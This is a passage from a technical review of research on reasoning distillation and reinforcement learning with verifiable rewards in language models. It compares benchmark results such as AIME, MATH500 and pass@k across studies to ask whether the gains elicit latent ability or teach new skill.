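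The second test varied the problems, using 500 easy ones from MATH, 500 harder ones from MATH, or 500 from past AIME exams, all with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Changing the problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points, to 51.5%. Ye and colleagues credit difficulty, but the hardest set also came from the same competition as the test, so familiarity with AIME-style questions could explain some of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the model trained on AIME problems also scored 91.2% on MATH500 without any training examples from MATH.

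From these results they propose the LIMO hypothesis (for "less is more"). If pretraining has given a model comprehensive knowledge of a field, a small number of well-designed demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning. Two conditions decide how many examples it takes:

- how complete the model's pretrained knowledge is;
- how well the examples work as "cognitive templates" that show the model how to use that knowledge.

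The hypothesis holds that the complexity of the task does not matter in itself. This is a stronger claim than the one Muennighoff and colleagues make, and the first condition makes it hard to refute, because any student's failure to improve can be blamed on incomplete knowledge. Testing the hypothesis requires measuring that knowledge before fine-tuning, for example with pass@k.

### The same traces on an older model

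Ye and colleagues did try to test the first condition. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an earlier model with the same architecture, on the identical 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. (With the revised data the scores were 9.2% and 63.3%.)

Qwen2.5 gained about 41 points from the traces, while Qwen1.5 can't have gained more than 10, even if it began at zero. A higher starting score therefore can't explain the whole gap between them. The older model evidently lacked something the traces did not supply.

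It is less clear which difference between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 was responsible. Ye and colleagues point to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. But the amount of data also grew, from about 3 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5 to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, according to Alibaba. Because the two models are nearly equal in size, that means about six times the pretraining compute. Their instruction tuning also differed, so the experiment can't separate the effects of better pretraining data, more compute and better instruction data.

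This comparison is the most interesting result in either paper for a compute cap, because it shows a low-compute distillation run failing when the student model had weaker prior training. But it covers only one pair of models, and although 817 traces could not make up the difference, it doesn't show whether a hundred times as many would have.

### What the student learns from a trace

If the student already knows the mathematics, the mathematics in the traces shouldn't matter much. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* by damaging the traces. They started with 4,618 correct traces from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version. Some versions changed the content of individual steps. Others changed the structure by reordering steps, deleting them or replacing them with steps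 from other traces. The average in this table covers AIME 2024, MATH500 and two other sets of competition problems, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct and undamaged | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Only traces with wrong answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits randomized | 0.0 | 2.7 |
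| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 10.0 | 44.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7% as the starting model's average, but the four scores it gives average 54.2%.)

Training only on traces with wrong answers lowered scores by 3.2 points on average, and most of that drop came from three problems on AIME 2024. This fits with s1, where nearly half of the traces failed the grader. Shuffling the steps, by contrast, removed most of the gain. The model trained on shuffled traces still wrote long responses full of words like "Alternatively", and over 92% of its responses opened with one, even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

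The digit test is the best evidence here that the student wasn't learning mathematics from the traces. Traces with mostly random digits are full of false arithmetic, yet training on them worked almost as well as training on correct ones. The wrong-answer test is weaker evidence because a trace can contain many sound steps and still reach a wrong answer. The problems QwQ got wrong were also probably harder than average, and if harder problems make better training data, as Ye and colleagues argue, that could have hidden some of the harm from training on wrong answers.

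Li, Cao and colleagues conclude from their structural results that the student has to learn a coherent order of steps, but scrambled traces might simply teach a bad habit. The model trained on steps from other traces ended up almost 10 points below the starting model, so the training did harm. Deleting the steps is a fairer test, because the remaining solution is coherent and correct, and it produced no gain either. Training on ordinary short solutions from a public dataset was worse still, lowering the MATH500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%. The student does seem to need to see the long working, including the dead ends and corrections.

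The student very likely had the mathematical knowledge already, but it did not normally work at length, trying an approach and abandoning it. Before training, it used about 825 tokens on an AIME 2024 problem and none of the reasoning keywords that Li, Cao and colleagues counted. Afterward, it used about 15,900 tokens and 261 keywords. The traces could have taught the student this way of working or made a rare behavior common.

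Making the starting model write more does not have the same effect, because the fine-tuned student had learned to make good use of the extra length. When Wu appended "Wait" twice to the starting model's responses, its average on AIME 2024 went from 13.3% to 15.6%.

### Is a small dataset evidence of elicitation?

The small number of examples is by itself weak evidence that distillation draws out latent ability, because long traces can hold enough information to teach some new skill. The s1 set, for example, contains about 4.7 million tokens.

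Li, Cao and colleagues found that adapters changing fewer than 5% of the model's parameters did about as well as full fine-tuning. Earlier work had found adapters to be poor at absorbing knowledge, so the researchers infer that long reasoning doesn't depend on much new knowledge. That inference is reasonable for facts, but 5% of 32 billion parameters is still 1.6 billion, a much looser limit on what training could add than the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained.

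Sampling the starting model is a more direct test. Muennighoff and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and took the most common one, but this majority vote still scored below s1-32B. That result does not rule out elicitation, because a majority vote can miss an ability the model has. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 10% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 30%. The vote will nearly always be wrong, even though there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the 64 attempts is right.

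Li, Cao and colleagues ran the version of the test that can detect a rare ability, sampling up to 128 answers per OlympiadBench problem from the starting model. They used a perfect judge to pick out a correct answer if there was one, which amounts to measuring pass@k. A student trained on 17,000 traces scored as well with a single attempt as its starting model did with the best of 2 to 16, and the starting model's score was still rising at 128. They saw the same relationship in weaker students such as Llama-3.1-8B, which scored below 10% on OlympiadBench even with eight attempts and barely improved with fine-tuning.

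On OlympiadBench, the starting model used about 1,275 tokens per attempt, while the student trained on 4,618 traces used about 8,600, nearly seven times as many. The student may be making several attempts within one response and choosing among them. Since it isn't told which attempt is correct, part of its gain would then be in recognizing good answers.

Most of this gain looks like elicitation by the pass@k standard. That isn't proof, because the student and the starting model can solve the same number of problems without solving the same ones, and a correct final answer may come from faulty reasoning.

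Even if the ability was latent, some of it may have come from the starting model's instruction tuning rather than its pretraining. A cap on pretraining compute would do little to limit instruction tuning, which takes little compute.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Four papers tested the same starting model on the same exam and got 13.3% (Wu), 16.5% (Ye and colleagues), 16.7% (Li, Cao and colleagues) and 26.7% (Muennighoff and colleagues). Differences in prompts and sampling settings probably account for much of this. The gain from s1 would be 37 points instead of 23 if measured from the lowest of these baselines. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that scores could change between runs with identical settings, because a tiny numerical difference can change the answer a long trace reaches.

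A score near 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 points, so the 7-point difference between s1 without budget forcing and the first version of LIMO means very little. The improvement over the starting model is much safer. It appears in all three of these distillation experiments, and on MATH500 the s1 gain amounts to 43 problems.

### Fresh problems and newer models

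The 2024 exam took place before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the model could have seen some of the problems in pretraining. The 2025 exam came after the release, which removes that worry. On the 2025 exam, s1-32B scored 26.7% without budget forcing and 36.7% with it, and GAIR-NLP reports 44.6% for the first LIMO model. Both models could still solve a fair number of new competition problems, though s1-32B did much worse than on the 2024 exam.

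Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a second model, s1.1, on the same 1,000 questions, but with traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. It scored 50.0% on the 2025 exam, solving seven more problems than s1-32B. This gain is somewhat hard to explain if distillation only activates latent ability, because only the teacher had changed. Either R1's traces were better templates for an ability the student already had, or they contained more that was new to it. The LIMO test with five levels of solutions shows that style alone can change a score by about 15 points, so the first explanation could account for much of the difference.

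A thousand traces have less room to improve newer starting models. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about an eighth of the parameters of s1-32B. Before any further training, it averaged 62.5% on AIME 2024, 45.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.0% on AIME 2026, an exam held after the model's release. Its responses to these problems were already 8,000 or 9,000 tokens long, so Alibaba's own training had already led it to produce long reasoning.

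The same paper then trained this model with itself as the teacher, in six runs that differed in how much text the model wrote for each training problem. Its average over the three AIME exams and another recent competition was 48.5% before training and between 48.5% and 50.0% afterward. Unlike s1, this method uses no stronger teacher, but the result suggests that the large gains achieved with little training in early 2025 depended partly on the choice of student. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had learned a good deal of mathematics but did very little long reasoning, which made it an unusually good candidate for training on a thousand traces.

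## What do more traces and larger students add?

If traces mainly draw out latent ability, scores should plateau early, at a level that depends on the student and not much on the teacher. If the traces teach new skill, scores should keep rising with more data and stronger teachers.

Both predictions have exceptions. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of fifty may need many examples before it solves it reliably, so a long, steady rise could still be elicitation. A better teacher may also help only because it writes better demonstrations, and their quality made a large difference in the LIMO experiments. Giving the same traces to different students helps separate these explanations.

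### More traces for a 32-billion-parameter student

Several groups have distilled reasoning into Qwen2.5-32B, using training sets of very different sizes. Muennighoff and colleagues collected most of the scores below. The s1.1 scores come from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) and probably include budget forcing.

| Training set | Traces | Teacher | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
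|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

(DeepSeek started from the base version of the model, the others from the instruction-tuned one.)

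The number of traces explains little here. Sky-T1 used 17 times as many traces as s1 but scored lower on AIME 2024 and MATH500. The teacher seems to matter more. Bespoke's developers drew their questions from the same sources as Sky-T1's but had R1 write the traces. This is close to a controlled comparison of teachers, although they also checked the answers differently. The student trained on R1's traces solved six more problems than Sky-T1 on AIME 2024 and 53 more on MATH500, where Sky-T1 scored slightly below the starting model.

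Among the three training sets with R1 as the teacher, going from 1,000 traces to 800,000 did not improve scores on MATH500 or GPQA Diamond. On AIME 2024, the score rose from 56.7% to 72.6%, or about five more problems solved with 800 times the data. Scores level off early, roughly as elicitation predicts, but the level they reach depends on the teacher. If distillation only elicits latent ability, that dependence has to come from the quality of the demonstrations.

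### A controlled experiment on a smaller student

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of traces. In most, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 traces and varied one step of the recipe at a time. They then used the best recipe to produce 1.2 million traces, with 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. Their paper gives scores for several amounts of this data, including scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

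| Traces | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

The shape of the curve depends on the test. Scores on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond had nearly levelled off by 100,000 traces. AIME 2024 scores kept rising, by about 22 points per tenfold increase in data between 12,000 and 100,000 traces and by about 14 per tenfold increase after that. Most of the gain on LiveCodeBench came with the last increase in data. Scores on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, did not improve with training, going from 12.7% to 10.2%. Guha and colleagues also found dips and jumps in their curves that retraining and retesting did not fully explain, so small differences between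 neighboring points mean little.

The AIME gain carries over to new problems. The researchers held back AIME 2025 until they had settled on a recipe, and the score on that exam rose from 8.0% to 53.3%.

A gain that continues past 100,000 traces is hard to describe as activating an ability the base model already had. The dataset is also large enough to contain a lot of new skill. Traces in the 12,000-trace run averaged about 11,600 tokens. At that length, 1.2 million traces would contain about 14 billion tokens, roughly 3,000 times as many as the s1 set. The student went through the data five times but still processed less than 0.5% as many tokens as it had in pretraining.

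More traces don't help if they are poor. When Guha and colleagues trained the same student on AM, a public set of 1.4 million traces, it scored 28.3% on AIME 2024, lower than when they trained it on 12,000 of their own traces.

Their smaller experiments give some idea of what the student takes from a good set:

- Covering more questions barely mattered. In science, about 2,000 questions with 16 traces each gave an average score of 36.2%, and 31,600 questions with one trace each gave 35.5%.
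- Removing traces with wrong answers did not help. In mathematics, filtering by a model that judged correctness gave 40.0% on average, against 41.6% for a random selection of the same size.
- The better problem-solver was not always the better teacher. R1 beats QwQ-32B, a later version of Sky-T1's teacher, by 9 points on CodeElo, a programming test. But students scored 29.5% on programming with QwQ's code traces and 27.2% with R1's.

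These results suggest that the student mostly learns a way of working, and that the solutions to particular problems matter less. The evidence isn't conclusive, because 16 attempts at one question may show several different techniques. The QwQ result also shows that a teacher's influence doesn't have to come from greater ability. Guha and colleagues saw something similar when they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the s1 traces. The student trained on those rewrites scored 87.0% on MATH500, compared with 93.0% for Gemini's traces and 95.4% for R1's.

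### Distillation against reinforcement learning

RLVR gives another way to estimate how much ability is latent, because the model learns only from its own attempts, not from a teacher's solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that on DeepSeek's largest model, reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) worked less well on smaller models. DeepSeek's distilled students outperformed the smaller models it trained directly with RLVR. In the main comparison, DeepSeek applied RLVR to the base version of Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, and the model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's traces instead.

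The difference of about 25 points is best read as an upper estimate of what the traces taught the student. On the teaching view, all of it comes from methods the student could not have found for itself. That is plausible, since R1's methods emerged from training a model with about 20 times as many parameters. But the comparison shows only what one reinforcement learning run achieved. A student might have the ability and still rarely produce a correct answer for training to reward, especially on hard problems, so a longer run or a better method might have drawn out more.

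### The same traces on students of different sizes

In *SCALE*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the same 800 traces. They had QwQ split each problem into smaller ones and reason at length only about the hard parts. Each score below averages eight attempts per problem.

| Student | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, before | 13.8 | 13.3 | 57.2 |
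| 14B, after | 27.5 (+13.8) | 20.0 (+6.7) | 61.9 (+4.7) |
| 32B, before | 17.9 | 16.7 | 68.8 |
| 32B, after | 53.3 (+35.4) | 39.2 (+22.5) | 86.2 (+17.5) |
| 72B, before | 17.9 | 12.9 | 66.9 |
| 72B, after | 54.2 (+36.3) | 47.5 (+34.6) | 88.1 (+21.3) |

The 14B student started only 4 points behind the others on AIME 2024 and finished 26 points behind. It had learned to reason at length, writing about 24,400 tokens per problem against 22,000 for the 32B student, but it gained less from the extra length. The traces were more useful to the larger models because of something their starting scores didn't reveal. That fits the elicitation view well, but larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so the same pattern would appear if the traces were teaching new skill.

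The contrast between student sizes is even sharper with Bespoke's 17,000 traces. Training on them raised the 32B student's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 63.3%. Guha and colleagues report 14.3% for a 7B student trained on the same set, which is about what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored before training.

With far more data, the differences between sizes shrink. DeepSeek fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen2.5 on its 800,000 examples, and its paper gives these scores for AIME 2024:

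| Student | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 28.9 | 55.5 | 69.7 | 72.6 |

The 32B student led the 14B student by 26 points after 800 traces and by 3 points after 800,000. The two experiments used different traces and different versions of the starting models (DeepSeek's two smallest students had extra pretraining in mathematics), so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Guha and colleagues' 7B student also came close to a larger student after training on many traces. It scored 69.0% with 1.2 million traces, within 4 points of DeepSeek's 32B student, with less than a quarter of the parameters and pretraining compute.

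More data can also help a student from a different family. Li, Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B barely improved on competition problems when they trained it on long traces. Guha and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of that model on 100,000 of their traces, and its score rose from 4.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 43.2% to 83.8% on MATH500. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still did better with the same traces, reaching 54.3% and 89.0%. So a weak start in mathematics didn't prevent a large gain, but it left Llama 17 points behind Qwen on AIME 2024.

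### When the teacher is too strong

Small students might fail to learn from a strong teacher because its reasoning is too far beyond them, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reported that small students often did better with a weaker teacher, or one that wrote shorter solutions. The paper compared students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on solutions to problems from MATH.

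Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, used the same data and code but also tested each student before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so the earlier comparison largely showed how much each student had declined. Too many parameter updates may have caused some of the decline, because scores on MATH500 fell less in runs with fewer updates.

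The s1 and LIMO sets contained problems selected for difficulty, which may explain why their gains seem to contradict this result. Most problems in MATH are easier, and a recent instruction-tuned model may already solve many of them. Training it to imitate solutions from another source to these problems can disrupt what it has already learned without adding much.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks on which distillation was more likely to help. They expected these to need something pretraining doesn't supply, and chose 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average, all from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. They also dropped the earlier study's rule of keeping a problem only if both of the teachers under comparison solved it. That rule takes away one of a strong teacher's main advantages, its ability to supply correct solutions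 to more problems.

When the researchers compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation now helped consistently on 11 of 15 tasks. On 8 of those 11, the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher, and this advantage shrank or reversed as student size increased, as the capacity gap predicts. This pattern appeared on only 2 of 10 tasks when they compared a teacher that wrote short solutions with one that wrote long ones. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, though the conclusions held on four tasks that the researchers repeated with three random seeds.

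When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's at every student size. But in closing nested brackets and sorting words, two tasks where the stronger teacher had supplied far more examples, most of its advantage disappeared when the researchers used equal amounts of data from each teacher. On those tasks, the stronger teacher had helped mainly by providing a larger number of correct examples, not by reasoning better in each one.

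### Continuing a teacher's solution

A more direct test of whether a trace is beyond a student is to give the student the beginning and let it continue. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, did this with 1,000 correct solutions and undistilled Qwen3 models of three sizes. They gave each model the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a solution and had it finish the solution four times from each point. Their measure, prefix recovery, is the share of these 12 attempts that end in the right answer.

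| Student | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prefix recovery (%) | 71.0 | 85.5 | 91.9 |

Even the smallest student could complete most of the solutions. Li, Guo and colleagues divided the solutions into a robust group and a fragile group according to how well the 0.6B student continued them. Recovery on the fragile group rose from 48.0% at 0.6B to 84.8% at 4B. Some of that rise is probably regression to the mean, because the group was chosen for the 0.6B student's poor results, and some of its failures would have been bad luck. The rise in the overall average doesn't have this selection effect.

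For the 0.6B student, robust solutions led fragile ones by 66 points when it was shown the first quarter of the text and by 23 points when it was shown three quarters. The student could often finish the last steps of a fragile solution but not work out the steps before them. A trace might teach such a student something, since it contains steps the student can follow but does not produce. A student that can already continue from the first quarter has much less to learn. But prefix recovery leaves out the case where the student sees none of the solution, so by itself it doesn't show how much the revealed part helped.

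The researchers also distilled from a teacher one size larger, using reverse KL on grade-school mathematics problems, and tested the students on OlympiadBench. The 0.6B student gained 4.3 points and the 1.7B student gained 2.6, but the 4B student gained nothing and the 8B student lost 1.0. The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the larger students' higher recovery.

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger students gained more. The difficulty of the material may explain the difference. A 4B model can already do almost everything in a grade-school solution, while a small student may be unable to use a long solution to a competition problem. The training method may be a simpler explanation for part of the Qwen3 result. Li, Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned the two smaller students but trained only adapters on the two larger ones, which may have limited the larger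 students' gains.

### Do the first traces elicit and later ones teach?

A student could get its first gains from elicitation and later ones from teaching. Early traces would get it to work at length and check its steps. Once it did this reliably, further improvement would have to come from learning techniques it lacked. A 32B student would reach that point quickly because it already has most of the techniques these exams require. A 7B student would have more to learn, which would explain why its AIME score was still rising after 100,000 traces.

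The results for Qwen2.5 fit this account reasonably well. A thousand well-chosen traces produced most of the 32B student's total gain, while the 7B student needed a hundred thousand or more to reach a similar score. Elicitation alone also does not easily explain how a small student could nearly catch up with one four times its size, since the smaller student should have less latent ability to draw out.

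But the 7B model may already have had the ability in a less reliable form. It solved 15% of AIME 2024 problems before any distillation, and the larger data sets may only have given it more practice at avoiding mistakes over thousands of tokens. Even a smooth rise in accuracy up to 1.2 million traces couldn't rule this out. To do that, researchers have to sample the starting model many times on the problems that the distilled student newly solves.

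## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Researchers have sampled starting models most heavily in the debate over RLVR. RLVR may only sharpen a model, raising the probability of solutions it already finds occasionally, or it may extend the model, bringing new problems inside its capability boundary. If RLVR regularly extends models, pretraining limits later training less than the elicitation view implies.

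### What RLVR can reinforce

RLVR can only reinforce an answer that the model has actually produced. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A group of attempts gives it no signal if all of them fail or all of them succeed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the probability that a group of $G$ attempts contains both a success and a failure:

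$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is almost 100% at $p = 0.5$, 28% at $p = 0.02$ and 0.8% at $p = 0.0005$. During training, the model therefore learns mostly from problems it already solves fairly often, and it learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

The model may still get better at such a problem, because every update changes parameters that all problems share. But training on one problem can also make the model worse at another. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, in 2% of attempts. Training reinforces its correct answers to A until it succeeds 60% of the time. In the process, the model stops trying the unusual approach that B needs, and its success rate on B falls to zero.

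| Samples ($k$) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, pass@k (%) | 2 | 8 | 28 | 73 | 92 |
| Trained model, pass@k (%) | 30 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Pass@1 has risen from 2% to 30%, while pass@128 has fallen from about 92% to 50%. The two curves cross at about 35 samples. (In a real model, the success rate on problem B would not be exactly zero, only too low to show up in 128 samples.)

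### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared RLVR models with the models that training had started from, in three domains:

| Domain | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
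| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the mathematics comparisons started from pure base models. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, response length limit and number of samples (usually 128 to 1,024).

The RLVR models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew, usually after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. Even an RLVR model that began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 eventually fell behind.

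Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved, because an average can hide a few newly solved ones. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not.

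To see how this develops, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | 0 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, pass@1 (%) | 9.9 | 26.1 | 33.6 | 42.5 |
| Training problems, pass@256 (%) | 67.2 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Held-out problems, pass@1 (%) | 10.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
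| Held-out problems, pass@256 (%) | 69.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. On held-out problems, pass@1 rose 15 points in the first 150 steps and pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose only 3 more points and pass@256 fell by over 4. Much of the narrowing thus came late, when the model was mainly improving on problems it had trained on. Five other RLVR algorithms left pass@256 on the held-out problems within about two points of the base model's. The evidence that RLVR did not extend the range of problems the model could solve is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always narrows that range.

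RLVR also makes a model's answers more alike. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still had the higher pass@k at large $k$. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's lead either. In the manual check of hard GSM8K problems, the base model had sound working for 24 of 25 problems and the RLVR model for 23.

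They also argue that the base model could already have written the RLVR model's solutions. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model:

$$\text{PPL} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

Here $p_1, \dots, p_T$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the text's $T$ tokens. The RLVR model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, in the same range as the base model's own more typical responses. This is the weakest part of the case, because it covers only two problems and because perplexity is an average over tokens, which can hide a few very improbable steps. Suppose the base model gives 990 tokens of a solution probability 0.9 and the other ten probability 0.001. The perplexity is 1.19, hardly more than the 1.11 it would be if every token had probability 0.9, but the chance of sampling all ten improbable tokens is 10⁻³⁰.

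### Similar gains without training

If RLVR only sharpens a model, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce much the same gains. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and rescales, so that likely responses become much more likely.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model can start a solution with one of two tokens. Token A has probability 0.4 and always leads to the same solution. Token B has probability 0.6 but can lead to two solutions, each with an overall probability of 0.3. Lowering the temperature so that each token's probability is raised to the fourth power weights A by $0.4^4$ and B by $0.6^4$, so the model picks B 84% of the time. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole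 solution to the fourth power instead. This weights A by $0.4^4$ and B by $0.3^4 + 0.3^4$, so the model picks A 61% of the time. Power sampling therefore favors a token that leads to one more likely solution over a token that leads to several less likely ones.

Nobody can compute these probabilities over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate them:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens.
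2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps either the rewrite or the old text, by a random rule that favors the one with the higher probability under the base model.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

Karan and Du's method uses no training and no answer checker, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They compared it with models trained with GRPO on the MATH training set. That training did not include HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

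| Model | Test | Base (%) | Low temperature (%) | Power sampling (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

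For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval. It also kept the base model's variety. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it stayed ahead of GRPO at every $k$ above 1. The Phi comparison is weak evidence, because GRPO hardly improved that model at mathematics and made it worse at programming. In mathematics, most of the gain over the base model comes from lowering the temperature, and power sampling added only another 3 to 8 points on MATH500.

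The results were different on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH500, power sampling scored 73.5%, ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature scored 71.1%, and the RLVR model scored 84.4%. On AIME 2024, the scores were 9.6%, 10.0% and 23.1%, respectively. On AIME 2025, power sampling beat ordinary sampling by 4 points but did no better than always taking the most likely token.

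The sampler may be partly responsible for the AIME result, since it nearly doubled the share of responses that never reached an answer, from 12.2% to 22.4%. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that it picks positions to rewrite uniformly, even though most positions have only one plausible token, so it converges slowly on its target responses. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster version that matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, though none of those tests is as hard as AIME. The AIME result therefore shows that this kind of sharpening can't replace RLVR there, but not that the base model lacks the ability.

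Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the solutions with occasional help. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions, they inserted the RLVR model's choice. The base model sampled everything else. These are the scores on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025:

| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 61.6 |
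| RLVR model | 19.8 | 61.4 |
| Base model with inserted tokens | 19.0 | 67.5 |

The base model could evidently carry out most of each solution once something else made a few of the choices for it. A simple rule could not easily imitate those choices. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RLVR model does, recovered about a third of the gain, but forcing it to write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of positions cut its score by more than half.

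The last column slightly qualifies Yue and colleagues' result. The RLVR model alone solved no more problems in 256 attempts than the base model. But its choices helped the base model solve more problems than the RLVR model solved alone, so it had learned something that its own pass@256 didn't show. The mixed method's lead over the base model could be chance, since the 95% interval just includes zero. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that RLVR created reasoning the base model could never have sampled.

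### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates base models' ability because it counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (for "chain of thought"), counts a correct answer only if the reasoning behind it is also correct and complete.

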